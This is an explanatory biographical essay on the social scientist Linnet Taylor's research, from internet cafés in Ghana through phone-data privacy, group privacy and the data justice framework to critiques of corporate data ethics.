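# Linnet Taylor: a career from development studies to international data governance

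## Early career and doctoral research on internet access in Ghana, to 2013

Linnet Taylor is a social scientist who studies what happens when governments, companies and aid agencies learn about people through digital data, and what rules should bind them. In October 2021 Tilburg University, in the Netherlands, made her Professor of International Data Governance in its law school, where her work has covered data and AI. Her next post, from September 2026, is at the International Institute of Social Studies of Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to the institute's *Appointment of Professor Linnet Taylor as Chair in Global Digital Politics*. She trained in development studies rather than law or computing, and wrote her doctorate on internet cafés in Ghana. Development studies is the study of poverty, inequality and social change, chiefly in lower-income countries.

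Taylor started in ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development), which covers research and aid work that uses digital technology to improve lives in poorer countries. Her later subject is datafication, the turning of people's activities, movements and characteristics into digital data that others can analyse and act on. Mobile phones connect the two subjects. In an interview, Taylor, Richterich and Abend's *Global Data Justice* (2019), she recalled that phones became widespread in lower-income countries around 2005, and that people almost everywhere then began producing data that outsiders could study without visiting. Data governance, the phrase in her Tilburg title, means the laws, rules, institutions and practices that determine who may collect and use data, for what purposes, and who is accountable for the results.

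### The route to research

Taylor read English literature at Peterhouse, Cambridge, and then worked as a theatre director, writer and journalist. Her first research job, according to Tilburg University's *Positive engagement with politics can strengthen the academic community*, was at the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, where she worked on migration and economic inequality. She also developed programmes there on economic security and human mobility, according to *Linnet Taylor*, a profile from Data-Pop Alliance, a network for research on data and development. She added technology to her research on migration during her doctorate at the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex, where she also belonged to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research.

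Tilburg University's staff profile lists both 2007 and 2008 as the start of Taylor's doctorate and 2012 as its end. The thesis is dated 2013, by which time she already held a research post at Oxford.

### The thesis

Taylor's *Global travellers on the digital dirt road* (2013) examines whether the movement of people between countries helps the internet spread in poor regions. Taylor hypothesised that people who travel, or who know people who travel, bring back equipment, money, skills and knowledge that a poor region lacks. Policymakers had mostly treated the "digital divide", the gap in access between rich and poor, as a matter of cables, regulation and aid projects.

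She collected four sets of data: a survey of internet cafés in northern Ghana and in Accra, the capital; an online survey of the northern cafés' users; a network study of the connections of café owners and of managers in more profitable parts of the IT sector; and in-depth interviews with policymakers and the donor organisations that funded ICT4D projects. She concluded that international mobility adds a good deal to what she calls adoption capacity, the ability of a place to take up a new technology. It let entrepreneurs get round gaps in local markets, gave them access to knowledge circulating abroad, and supported private cafés that served the people hardest to reach. The thesis ends with suggestions for ICT4D and migration policy, two fields that seldom shared an agenda.

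### The cafés

The café survey best shows how the argument works and where it is weak. Taylor published it in *Paths to viability* (2011), a working paper of Oxford's International Migration Institute. Other researchers had studied the cafés' customers. Burrell's *Producing the internet and development* (2012), for instance, is an ethnography of internet café use in Accra. Taylor studied the cafés as businesses, and presented her study as the first detailed one in Ghana to do so.

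The cafés were hard to run. Over the six months of the research, operators reported losing their broadband connection for an average of three days a week, without compensation. New computers carried heavy import taxes, so northern owners made do with machines from 1997, bought second- or third-hand at a port 700 kilometres away. No institution in the three northern regions taught café operators to network, program or repair computers. Yet demand was clear. In 2007 Ghana had 28 internet users for every subscriber, compared with three in the United States, which suggests that most people went online through somebody else's connection.

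No list of cafés existed, so Taylor made one. With local assistants, above all Latif Issah, her co-researcher in two of the northern regions, she worked outward from the regional capitals and asked each owner about the nearest competitor. She found 68 cafés in the north this way, and later learned of two more whose owner had avoided the study. For comparison, she surveyed all 27 cafés in two Accra neighbourhoods, Adabraka and Kokomlemle. A structured questionnaire covered travel, contacts abroad, assets and profits. Few owners knew their profits exactly, so she asked about daily or weekly takings and costs and calculated averages from those.

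In about 43 per cent of the 95 businesses, a high share for a poor region, an owner or partner had been outside Africa, usually for trade or work. But the data did not at first support the main hypothesis. Owners who had travelled showed no higher spending, profit or return on investment than those who had not. Taylor had reason to expect them to do better, since people who can afford to migrate tend to start out richer and might look more successful even if travel had taught them nothing.

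Taylor found a gap in profits when she separated working abroad from only going there. Owners who had worked outside Africa had a median net profit of 219.5 cedis a month (about $153), against 115 cedis (about $80) for the rest. She writes that a statistical test confirmed the difference, but its p-value of 0.1 is too weak to support that claim. If working abroad made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, and the usual standard in social science is one in twenty. The test also compares means, whereas the figures above are medians, and the two can differ considerably in small-business accounts.

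The evidence on bookkeeping is firmer. Owners who had travelled outside Africa were more likely to keep accounts (p < 0.01), and almost none of them had worked in IT while away. Taylor took this as a sign that people pick up general business habits abroad, but it could equally be that people who keep accounts are more likely to get visas. Her most hopeful result was that, among owners who had worked abroad, those who were under 30 or had not finished high school had a mean return on investment more than twice that of their older counterparts. But they made up only a third of the owners who had worked abroad, perhaps a dozen people, and the p-value was again 0.10.

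In a conference version of *Paths to viability*, Taylor reports that equipment, money and knowledge from abroad went mainly to owners who had never left Africa. They got it from relatives, friends, business associates, and sometimes a foreign volunteer they had met briefly or someone they knew only online. These non-migrants were 57 per cent of the sample, so some majority is unsurprising. Stronger evidence comes from the young and less educated owners, who were much less likely to have left Africa (p = 0.001) but showed no clear difference from older owners in whether they received help from abroad. Money came mostly through family, while technical knowledge came just as readily through looser acquaintances, which matches the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that weak ties carry new information better than close ones.

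### Fuzzy-set analysis

In the second half of the paper, Taylor uses fuzzy-set Qualitative Comparative Analysis, a method developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin. It identifies combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome, whereas a conventional regression estimates how much each factor contributes on average. It also allows for several different combinations leading to the same outcome. This suits a trade in which one owner might rely on a salary and a bank loan, and another on a relative abroad.

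The researcher first chooses an outcome, such as breaking even, and a few conditions that might explain it. Each café then gets a score between 0 and 1 on each condition. Some conditions, like keeping accounts, are yes-or-no. Others are "fuzzy", meaning that a café can belong partly to a set. For foreign inputs, a café with no contributors abroad scored 0, and one with two or more counted as a full member. A café with one contributor scored near the middle, because Taylor reasoned that a single helper abroad might be a coincidence.

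Four conditions give sixteen possible combinations, and the researcher lists them all in a "truth table" and sees which cafés fall where. Each combination gets a consistency score, which for yes-or-no conditions is just the share of its cafés that show the outcome. Six cafés, for example, belonged to owners with another business and a salaried job but no loans. Five of the six were less than about three years old, so that combination scores 0.83 as a path to being a new business. For fuzzy scores the formula is

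consistency = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Xᵢ

where Xᵢ is how far café i belongs to the combination and Yᵢ how far it shows the outcome. The researcher sets a cutoff and discards the combinations below it. Software then simplifies the rest by ordinary logic: if the outcome turns up with A and B, and also with A and without B, then B can go. A last measure, coverage, gives the share of the cafés with the outcome that a combination accounts for.

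Taylor ran four such models. The first and third mainly used local resources as conditions, while the second and fourth mainly used mobility and foreign contacts. The models' truth tables cover 93 of the 95 cafés.

| Outcome | Conditions in the model | Combination with the widest coverage | Consistency | Coverage | Share of all cafés with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open three years or less | Second business, salaried job, bank loan, other loan | No second business and no loan of either kind | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
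| Open three years or less | Migration, non-Ghanaian contacts, foreign inputs, being young or less educated | Young or less educated, with non-Ghanaian contacts | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Breaking even | Accounts, technical skill, formal education, broad networks | Keeps accounts and has technical skill | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Breaking even | Work abroad, foreign inputs, being over 30, non-Ghanaian contacts | Under 30, with no foreign contacts or inputs | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

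The finding in the first row led to the question in the second. The most common kind of new café belonged to someone with no other business and no credit, so Taylor asked what these owners were using instead. Many were young, could not travel, and were making foreign acquaintances who had not yet sent them anything. In the conference version she calls this "a picture of optimism rather than achievement".

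The result for formal education was the oddest. It appears in the third model only as an absent condition, in that some owners with little schooling broke even through bookkeeping or broad networks. An earlier study of self-employment in Zimbabwe had found education important, but the people in it could get loans, while only 14 per cent of Taylor's owners had ever got one. Taylor argues that schooling helps when a business can borrow and plan, and that skill at solving problems and finding supplies elsewhere matters more when it cannot. Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two studies in two countries.

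The last column of the table matters most for judging the method. About 71 per cent of all the cafés broke even, so a condition unrelated to breaking even would still score about 0.71 for consistency. In the fourth model, which was meant to test mobility, Taylor set the cutoff at 0.709, no higher than that score and below the 0.75 she cites as the conventional minimum. Two combinations that include working abroad meet that minimum, at 0.78 and 0.75, but the path with the widest coverage involves no foreign connection. Of the 36 owners who had worked abroad, 28 (78 per cent) broke even, compared with 38 of the other 57 (67 per cent). If four fewer of the 36 had broken even, the two rates would have been equal.

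Taylor's survey of 95 cafés was close to a full count in the north, so its description of who ran the cafés there, where they had been and who helped them does not depend on the luck of a sample. The Accra figures cover two neighbourhoods, which Taylor chose partly to avoid areas with many expatriates or northern migrants, and they do not represent the whole city. The survey is less able to establish what caused cafés to succeed, because it recorded each business at one moment and included only those still open. It therefore cannot show whether owners with foreign contacts had failed as often as others. Taylor acknowledges some of these limits, noting that low coverage means no single factor or combination ensures success and calling for research that follows businesses over time.

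### The providers that donors had overlooked

The study's most durable finding depends little on this framework. Taylor found commercial internet cafés across a region where average literacy was 29 per cent, and they were full of customers even in the most remote places. She inferred that the owners understood the market better than the national communications provider did. Researchers and donors concerned with internet access in poor countries had looked mainly at non-profit projects, such as the telecentres run by local governments, churches and charities. Taylor left telecentres out of her study, so she could not say which kind of provider reached more people or cost less.

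Most of the cafés that relied on help from abroad were only minimally profitable, and Taylor wrote that such transfers were "no panacea". She argued that development agencies should help small, poorly connected entrepreneurs make and use foreign contacts, because a good part of the local internet already depended on them. A later article from the doctoral research, *Inside the black box of internet adoption* (2015), calls these entrepreneurs "a neglected resource" in policy on internet access. Almost all the owners who had travelled abroad had done so without the help of any organisation, and none had come home through a formal return programme.

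## Big data and development at Oxford and Amsterdam, 2012 to 2016

Taylor's research moved from internet cafés to big data in 2012, when she took a postdoctoral post at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. Big data are very large digital datasets, most of them by-products of calls, searches and payments, and most of them held by companies. She took a second postdoctoral post at the University of Amsterdam in 2014. In these two posts she developed a concern behind much of her later work, that poor people become easier to control when data make them easier to count.

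### Two postdoctoral posts

Taylor's Oxford post was part of the Oxford Internet Institute project *Accessing and Using Big Data to Advance Social Science Knowledge*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded the project from October 2012 to May 2014. Social scientists had long relied on surveys and fairly small samples. Some could now use records of what whole populations did from moment to moment, but nobody had properly documented who obtained such data, or how. The team planned case studies in universities, companies and government. Eric Meyer and Ralph Schroeder between them gave 13 of the 14 presentations that the institute lists.

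Taylor wrote two conference papers with Meyer and Schroeder in 2013. One, for the American Sociological Association, covered research on Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, and the "uses and disadvantages of scientificity" in social research. The other, *The Boundaries of Big Data*, was for an information science meeting in Montreal. Exaly (2024), a publication index, lists two articles by Taylor from 2015, one on Wikipedia research and one on big data as a tool of development policy.

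In Amsterdam she held a Marie Curie fellowship, an EU-funded research post, in the department of International Development Studies. According to Tilburg University, her project there concerned ethical frameworks for the use of big data in development policy. Her best-known article on phone data, *No place to hide* (2016), came out during the fellowship but reports research she did at Oxford with the Sloan funding, including 60 interviews.

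### Counting the uncounted

Taylor was drawn to a sudden supply of information about places that had very little of it. Many low-income countries had weak official statistics, and many of their people had no birth certificate, land title or bank account, but increasingly they had phones. In Africa the share of people with a mobile subscription rose from 12.4 per cent in 2005 to 63.5 per cent in 2012, according to *No place to hide*. The first researchers to track people's movements by phone installed software on the phones of consenting volunteers. They soon began getting records directly from phone companies, and the studies grew larger. A 2012 study of Rwanda covered 1.5 million users.

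*In the name of Development* (2015), by Taylor and Dennis Broeders, argues that this supply of commercial data shifted power within international development. Governments and aid agencies needed the companies that held the data, and the resulting partnerships made those companies development actors in their own right. Commercial data also began to form the basis of "data doubles" of whole countries, digital portraits that supplement national statistics and sometimes replace them. A data double can add to what a government knows, but if it replaces a census, the government depends on a company for basic facts about its own population.

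Taylor and Broeders describe a shift from legibility to visibility. Legibility is the political scientist James Scott's word for what a state achieves when it registers and classifies its people so that it can govern them. People generally know when they are answering a census, but they become visible simply by using a phone, usually to a company first. In their view, development projects are a by-product of a larger business in information.

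Many development researchers welcomed the new data because a ministry that could see where poor people lived could send them services. The title of a 2014 United Nations report, *A World That Counts*, reflected this optimism. Surveillance scholars had studied how being visible to the powerful affects people, and they warned of manipulation and control, but they had worked mainly on rich countries. In the 2019 interview by Taylor and colleagues, Taylor traces her later work on data justice to the tension between these two fields, which had developed with little contact.

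She thinks both sides have a point. People without identity documents do need data that count them, but she considers this kind of counting surveillance whatever its purpose, and says surveillance usually ends up being used for control. Her evidence for that pattern also comes from a rich country, since she cites books by John Gilliom and Virginia Eubanks about poor Americans. She needs less evidence for her objection to a double standard, which is that Westerners who dislike what the US National Security Agency does with their data in the name of protecting them should be slow to recommend the same treatment for people in poverty.

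### What a phone record gives away

The main case in *No place to hide* is the Data for Development challenge of 2012–13, in which the phone company Orange gave researchers the records of about five million customers in Côte d'Ivoire. No phone company had previously released such data from an African country to researchers in general. About 150 teams, mostly of mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, received the records.

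A call record shows which number contacted which, when, and through which antenna, but not what was said. Orange removed the users' identities and released the data in four parts: records of 2.5 billion calls and text messages, the movements of 50,000 users in fine detail over two weeks, the movements of 500,000 users in coarser detail over a longer period, and the contact networks of 5,000 users.

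Movement is the simplest thing to infer. If a phone uses an antenna in a northern village one day and an antenna in Abidjan the next, its owner has probably travelled. Two-thirds of the 74 papers at the conference that followed the challenge tracked mobility. Poverty is harder to infer because the analyst needs a proxy, something in the records that tends to go with being poor, such as how people buy airtime. Ideally the analyst surveys a small sample of the same users, learns which patterns go with low income, and applies them to everyone else. Without a survey or some other check, the analyst is guessing that the proxy indicates poverty.

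Even movement is harder to infer from phone data than it seems, especially among poor people. Several people may share one phone, and one person may carry several SIM cards to improve the chance of a signal. Someone who runs out of credit or battery still appears to be near the last antenna their phone reached. Remote areas have few antennas, so a large crowd fleeing into a forest may barely register, and people can disappear from the data when they are in most danger.

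Orange gained good publicity in Europe, and the researchers gained publications. The phone users might eventually gain better transport or disease control. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, for example, researchers used phone data to direct cholera prevention to people leaving the capital. But Orange did little to publicise the challenge in Côte d'Ivoire. Peter van der Mede, who led one of the teams, told Taylor how strange it was to present a transport model for Côte d'Ivoire at a conference that nobody from the country attended. In *Left to Other Peoples’ Devices*, Mann similarly complains that many projects in the field take data from African organisations for experts in rich countries to analyse, and justify this on humanitarian grounds.

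Phone users bore the risk of Orange's data release. The company found no local law to govern the release, so it wrote its own rules and had the researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement. Two computer scientists, Kumar Sharad and George Danezis, then described an attack that needed little computing. In a village with few phones, everyone knows who calls the most. An attacker who persuades that person to sell their call history can match it to the anonymous records, and then identify many of the other users without their consent. Orange added an ethical review to its second challenge, which used data from Senegal, and the reviewers saw significant potential for misuse in proposals to base Ebola quarantine policy on the movements of groups.

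Taylor's wider argument is about function creep, in which data collected for one purpose come to be used for others. The sociologist David Lyon places surveillance on a scale from care to control. In the United States, phone location data at first went only to the emergency services, and later to the police as well. Taylor expects the same to happen with migration data, since a model that helps aid workers find people fleeing a disaster could also help a government stop them at its border. Because each step is small, it is hard to say where acceptable uses end.

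Taylor's case shows convincingly that phone data were easily shared and subject to few rules. On migration control, it shows only what governments could do, and she writes that the lack of an international legal framework for sharing the data still held them back. She concludes that self-regulation by companies and researchers is not enough, and calls for some form of continuing arbitration between the right to be seen and the right to be left alone, without specifying who should do it.

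### Critical data studies

This way of reading phone records belongs to critical data studies, which treats data as a product of choices and power rather than a neutral record. The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher called for such a field in 2014 in *What does a critical data studies look like*, published by Society & Space. They complained that existing criticism of big data was witty but piecemeal, and offered seven "provocations" as the basis for more systematic criticism.

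Taylor replied in 2015, in *Towards a contextual and inclusive data studies*, that the field also had to become more global. Researchers focused on the United States because its online population supplied the most data, and the size of the datasets encouraged them to treat the results as universal. People outside the global elite already owned more than half of the world's mobile phones, but their older handsets produced sparser data, and there were fewer surveys to check those data against. Companies skewed the data further, because new users whose free internet access covered only Facebook and a few partner services left traces only of their use of those services.

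Dalton, Taylor and Thatcher then interviewed one another for *Critical data studies* (2016), a dialogue on the field's stakes and responsibilities. In it, Taylor explains how the digital divide had changed since her research in Ghana. Once more people were online, researchers began asking who could use and profit from the data. The dialogue also describes a gap in how well data can represent different people. A city dweller in a rich country generates data all day through devices, street sensors and government records, while a poor villager generates far less.

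An analyst who infers poverty from a proxy such as airtime learns nothing about people too poor to have a phone. Taylor asks researchers to explain which proxy they chose and whether they tested it, and to consider what will happen to the people it identifies. She gives the example of researchers who claim to find undocumented workers from their phone traces. Even if the method is accurate, most of what happens to undocumented people after someone identifies them does not benefit them.

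Her complaints conflict, because fuller data on poor people would represent them better but also expose them more. Taylor recognises this and tried to deal with it in the data justice framework she published in 2017.

### Group privacy

Phone records also raised the problem of group privacy, which privacy law had largely not addressed. Group privacy is the protection of people as members of groups that data analysis creates or reveals, even when nobody identifies a single individual. Taylor's work on it began with a chance conversation with the philosopher Luciano Floridi at Oxford in early 2014. That September they held a workshop in Amsterdam with the privacy researcher Bart van der Sloot, and several of its papers became chapters of Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot's *Group Privacy* (2017). Edward Bloustein had used the phrase in 1978 for individuals' interest in associating with others,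 but the editors wanted to know whether a group could have privacy of its own.

Data protection law covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Companies that share data therefore remove the names, or make the records less detailed until each person's record matches many others. Suppose a company places every user in a group of 100 people with matching records. If all 100 belong to a persecuted minority in one valley, an attacker knows enough to act against the group without identifying anyone in it.

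Taylor's own chapter collects cases of this kind. In the Rwandan genocide, killers chose victims by perceived ethnicity rather than individual identity. Phone data can show where migrants crossing the Mediterranean set out from, and a state could use this to decide whom to rescue. In 2014, the Liberian authorities fenced off a slum to contain Ebola, with healthy residents inside. Taylor fears that coarse phone data would encourage more such quarantines, because the data show roughly where people are but not who is ill.

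Her strongest case is that of Nathaniel Raymond's team at Harvard, which searched satellite images of Sudan for signs of massacres during the conflict of 2011 and updated its findings daily. The sharpest images then available to civilian researchers had a resolution of 50 centimetres, which was too coarse to identify anyone. But Raymond told Taylor of "circumstantial and anecdotal evidence" that people on the ground were acting on the team's reports, and unknown adversaries appeared to be hacking its communications.

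That falls short of proof, and Taylor says her three main cases deal with potential harm. One of her supporting examples fits the argument badly. In Kenya in 2012, someone allegedly took customer details from the mobile payment service M-Pesa to register false supporters for new political parties. That required real people's personal records, and ordinary data protection is meant to prevent such misuse.

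### Whether an algorithm's group can hold a right

People whom an algorithm has sorted into a group may never learn that the group exists, and so may be unable to hire a lawyer together as a trade union can. Helm also identifies this difficulty in a review of the literature, *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*. In Eindhoven, for instance, a city project used scents, lights and colours to influence how people behaved in its nightlife district, and those people formed a group only because they were there that evening.

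In their 2017 book, Taylor and her co-editors illustrate an objection to group privacy with the passengers on a bus, who change at every stop. The objection is that if nobody can determine who belongs to a group, nobody can attribute anything stable to it, including a right. Only the individuals persist, so on this view group privacy can be no more than the sum of their separate privacies.

They reply that this gets the order wrong, because no group exists until somebody picks a property to sort people by. On a bus, sorting by "child" produces a set of people who may need an adult with them, and sorting by "retired" produces a set who may be due a discount. Whoever picks the property creates the group and can wrong it in the same act, for example by sorting Muslims from Christians for a hostile purpose. The members can be wronged in this way without knowing that the group exists.

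The editors also distinguish "their" privacy, which is the members' privacy added up, from "its" privacy, which would belong to the group as a whole. The first is like colour, since a set of objects is blue if every object in it is blue. The second is like weight, since a set can be heavy even if every object in it is light.

This answers the objection that the group is too vague to identify, but it does not show that the group has an interest of its own, distinct from those of its members, for a right to protect. The group interests listed in the book's conclusion make this harder to show. A minority may want schooling in its own language, and a sect may want to meet in secret, and both are interests in continuing as a group. People whom an algorithm has clustered against their will mainly want the cluster not to exist. A right belonging to the cluster would therefore be a right to be dissolved,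 which makes more sense as a claim by the people in it.

The editors concede that group privacy has "little to no legal traction". By their account, the European Court of Human Rights does not let groups complain as groups, and it has heard privacy complaints from organisations in only about ten cases. Their practical proposals avoid the question of who holds the right and do not require the group to be a legal person. Data protection authorities could investigate before any processing starts, without waiting for a complaint, and an NGO could act for people who do not know they have been sorted into a group.

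Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar who contributed to the book, warned, however, that rights for the many can cause vulnerable individuals to be overlooked. Feminist scholars had made a similar point about privacy in the home, which can hide abuse. The editors agree, and add that a government might claim to have respected rights because it had assessed the risks to the population as a whole. They therefore want group privacy to supplement individual privacy, and to develop case by case from problems such as genetic profiling.

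In her chapter, Taylor argues for starting where people have the least power. She writes that measures preventing an authority from targeting a group for violence will also prevent discriminatory health insurance premiums elsewhere, but measures designed for the insurance problem will not prevent the violence. The second claim is persuasive, but the first is optimistic, since an insurer can legally sort customers in ways that rules written for a conflict zone might not cover.

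## Tilburg and the Global Data Justice project, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Taylor joined the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), part of Tilburg University's law school. TILT has around 80 researchers from law, philosophy, the social sciences, public administration and management, who study how new technologies affect people's rights and whether the law should regulate those technologies. Taylor taught data ethics, law and policy there, and was an associate professor by 2019. Her earlier work on phone data had left open the question of how to count poor people without exposing them, and she took up that question in her research at Tilburg.

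### Three pillars

In 2017, Taylor brought together several strands of research on data justice that had appeared since 2014, according to *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers. Her paper *What is data justice* (2017) defines the term as fairness in how people are seen, represented and treated because of the digital data they produce. She argued that a society needs an idea of data justice before it can decide how to use data ethically, just as it needs an idea of justice before it can establish the rule of law. Her framework has three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology, and non-discrimination. *Data Justice in Practice* lists two freedoms under each.

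Visibility combines access to representation through data with informational privacy. Taylor thinks people should be visible when it benefits them and able to withdraw when it does not. Engagement with technology combines a share in the benefits of data with the freedom to choose which technologies to use. For example, Taylor says in the 2019 interview by Taylor and colleagues that a school or police force should not be able to make people contact it through WhatsApp or Facebook, because that passes their data to companies.

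Non-discrimination means being able to challenge bias and being protected from discrimination in the first place. Taylor holds governments responsible for much of this. She supports teaching people about data so they can join the public debate, but objects when governments and companies use "data literacy" to make individuals responsible for what happens to their data. The markets that process the data are opaque by design, and even researchers know little about them.

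The pairs of freedoms reflect Taylor's debt to the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's capabilities approach judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education or having a political voice. Sen compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Neither eats, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Similarly, a villager who cannot afford a phone and a city dweller who has given one up may leave equally few traces in the data, but only the city dweller chose to. Counting only how many people are online would not capture this difference. Taylor therefore writes the names of two pillars as "(in)visibility" and "(dis)engagement".

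### The Aadhaar database

Taylor's main example is Aadhaar, India's national identity system and the world's largest biometric population database. Indians used it to claim welfare, but companies also used it to check people's identity and credit. In a 2019 article for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, she describes how Aadhaar brought those companies into contact with official records of who was poor and who received which benefits.

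All three pillars apply. On visibility, registration helped people whom officials had been able to ignore, but it also showed companies who was poor. On engagement, people who depend on welfare can hardly refuse to register, so they have not chosen the commercial use of their records. On non-discrimination, Taylor warns that others could use the database to exclude transgender people or people with HIV, though she describes no case of this.

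On 26 September 2018, India's Supreme Court stopped companies from requesting details from Aadhaar records but let the database continue. According to Taylor, the court reasoned that many people were losing welfare because they had no official registration, and that this was more unfair than the commercial use of the records.

In the interview, Taylor also quotes a warning that combining biometric data with SIM cards "poses grave threats to individual privacy, liberty and autonomy". She presents it as the court's opinion, but it comes from the lone dissent of Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. The majority did agree that the government could not force people to link their phones to Aadhaar.

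The judges' disagreement shows a limit of the framework. Both the majority and Chandrachud could have appealed to the visibility pillar, the majority because Aadhaar gave poor people access to representation and Chandrachud because it threatened their privacy. The pillar covers both interests but does not rank them. The engagement pillar gives clearer guidance. Taylor holds that if people cannot choose whether to deal with an institution, the dealings should not involve the commercial sale of their data, and that rule supports the court's restriction on companies.

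### The project and its method

In September 2017 the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds researchers' own projects through competitive grants, gave Taylor a Starting Grant to develop the framework. These grants help researchers build a team two to seven years after finishing their doctorates. The Global Data Justice project received €1,495,986 and ran from 1 March 2018 to 28 February 2023, according to Opendata, web and dolomites, a website that republishes EU research data.

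Taylor thought a global system of data governance was already emerging from laws, norms and markets, and she wanted to steer it towards social justice. Most researchers and regulators dealt with abuses one at a time, which she compared to whack-a-mole. She wanted to use such cases to work out what general limits data use should have.

In the first of the method's two stages, the team would do fieldwork in different regions on "moments of truth", when people notice that nobody is governing data adequately. Taylor borrowed the term from Esther Görnemann of Vienna University of Economics and Business. Examples include Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. People in different countries may define privacy differently, but the team could compare the concerns they raised at such moments and look for common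 ground.

The second stage was public debate about the fieldwork's findings. This idea also came from Sen, who argued that people should decide which capabilities matter through public reasoning. The original plan was to test the framework in debates in nine places around the world, and it is still listed on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds.

A moment of truth can only reveal a problem that people notice. Taylor's earlier work on group privacy concerned people who never learn that an algorithm has sorted them and therefore have nothing to react to. In one part of the project, the team avoided this difficulty by running browser tests in more than 50 countries to find out which trackers load on each country's own websites. The aim was to map a data market that users cannot see.

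### Fieldwork and findings

The project had three case studies. In Kenya, the team studied biometric systems in health and civil registration, and mobile financial services. In Singapore, it observed policy and legal meetings and interviewed people shaping the country's data economy. The third study tracked how humanitarian organisations set standards for identification, mobile technology and digital finance.

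The Kenyan findings are the most detailed. Hellen Mukiri-Smith, a doctoral researcher at TILT who wrote with Taylor on human rights, technology and poverty, appears to have written *Extracting and exploiting vulnerability*, a 2024 Tilburg thesis credited to Smith. The thesis covers three digital loan platforms and two digital identity platforms. It draws on 105 interviews with officials, companies and charities, and on 28 focus groups with people the platforms affected.

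Smith's main claim is that these platforms exploit people's vulnerability rather than their data. In Smith's view, lenders profit because borrowers have few other options, and data are only a means to that end. Smith traces the problem to regulation that grew out of deals between powerful national and international actors, with aid playing a part. If Smith is right, better data governance, the subject of the project, would leave much of the exploitation in place. The interviews and focus groups are good evidence of how the exploitation works, but they cannot show how many borrowers it affects.

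Aaron Martin worked on humanitarian topics. He wrote with Taylor about identification and displaced people, and with Giulia Balestra about "regulatory sandboxes", in which organisations test new technology under a regulator's supervision. Taylor and Mukiri-Smith examined the related case of the Rohingya, a stateless people from Myanmar. Myanmar forces them to carry identity cards that classify them as non-citizens. When they flee to Bangladesh, the UN refugee agency asks them to accept biometric cards, which many see as serving the same purpose.

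Taylor and Mukiri-Smith argue that rights come from citizenship, which is a political settlement, and that an identity card does not guarantee citizenship. They are responding to advocates of digital identity, who often present registration as a route to rights. In 2013 a court in the Dominican Republic took citizenship from people of Haitian descent on the grounds that officials had issued their papers improperly. The example supports the argument well, because those people already had the documents that registration is supposed to provide.

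Siddharth de Souza brought research on law and development to the team. De Souza and Martin (2021) describe the project as seeking the views of civil society organisations, technology companies and policymakers. Shazade Jameson studied how city governments use data, according to an AMLD conference profile (*Shazade Jameson*). Joan López Solano worked on EU data policy and on technology in the pandemic.

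In 2020 Taylor, Jameson, Martin and Gargi Sharma published *Data Justice and COVID-19*, a free book in which scholars, journalists and activists described how emergency powers were changing the use of surveillance technology in their countries. Taylor also wrote about the politics of pandemic data, and in 2021 published an article on digital vaccine certificates with Stefania Milan, Michael Veale and Seda Gürses.

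The project's formal reporting contains little about its conclusions. CORDIS's *Global data justice in the era of big data*, the report for the last six months of the grant, still presents the data analysis of 2020–21 as work in progress. It mentions international meetings but not how many of the nine debates took place, and it includes no results from the tracking study. No title in its list of publications mentions Singapore.

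The clearest conclusions are in a study for the European Parliament, Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues' *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (2022). It proposes four benchmarks for judging a system of data governance:

- It should preserve and strengthen public infrastructure and public goods.
- It should be inclusive.
- People should be able to contest decisions and hold somebody accountable for them.
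- It should take responsibility for effects in the rest of the world.

These benchmarks shift the framework from what a person should be free to do, as described in the 2017 pillars, to what institutions should provide. That makes them easier to apply to legislation, and the study uses them to assess the EU's AI Act, Data Governance Act and Data Act.

In *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) connect the benchmarks to the 2017 framework. They use the benchmarks to assess arrangements such as data cooperatives, public data trusts and indigenous data sovereignty, asking whether each would redistribute power.

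### What company ethics is for

While Taylor's team was looking for principles, technology companies were publishing their own. Taylor and Lina Dencik, a media scholar at Cardiff University, examined the companies' principles in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020). They drew on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019, including interviews and observation from Taylor's projects in Amsterdam and Tilburg. They added a final set of eight or nine interviews (the article gives both numbers) with campaigners, ethicists and company staff, all of whom lived or worked in Europe.

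They found that companies tended to announce ethics initiatives when their reputation was suffering and regulation seemed possible. The Dutch bank ING said it had set up a data ethics council after well-publicised mistakes in reusing customers' data. Facebook formed an ethics working group in 2016 after using data in ways its users did not expect, and its review did not cover the company's labour practices. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, told the European Parliament that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" from the group's document.

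Taylor and Dencik distinguish micro-ethics from macro-ethics. Micro-ethics concerns how individual employees should behave, for example by respecting privacy and obtaining consent. Macro-ethics concerns how society should govern a technology and where its limits should be. An employee can follow every rule of micro-ethics while working for a company whose business violates people's rights.

Palantir, an American data analytics company, is their main example. It promised rigorous privacy policies in its software for police forces, but critics of data-driven policing were more worried about discrimination. Courtney Bowman, who helped run Palantir's privacy team, told the researchers that the ethics process helped recruit graduates who would otherwise have refused to work there. When asked whether the team or the company's outside advisers could veto a project, Bowman said, "I wouldn't characterise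 it as an explicit veto."

The ethics committee of DeepMind Health, a Google subsidiary, had more independence. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers. They publicly questioned whether the company could keep patients' data away from Google's profit-making business. The committee ended in 2018, when Google absorbed DeepMind Health.

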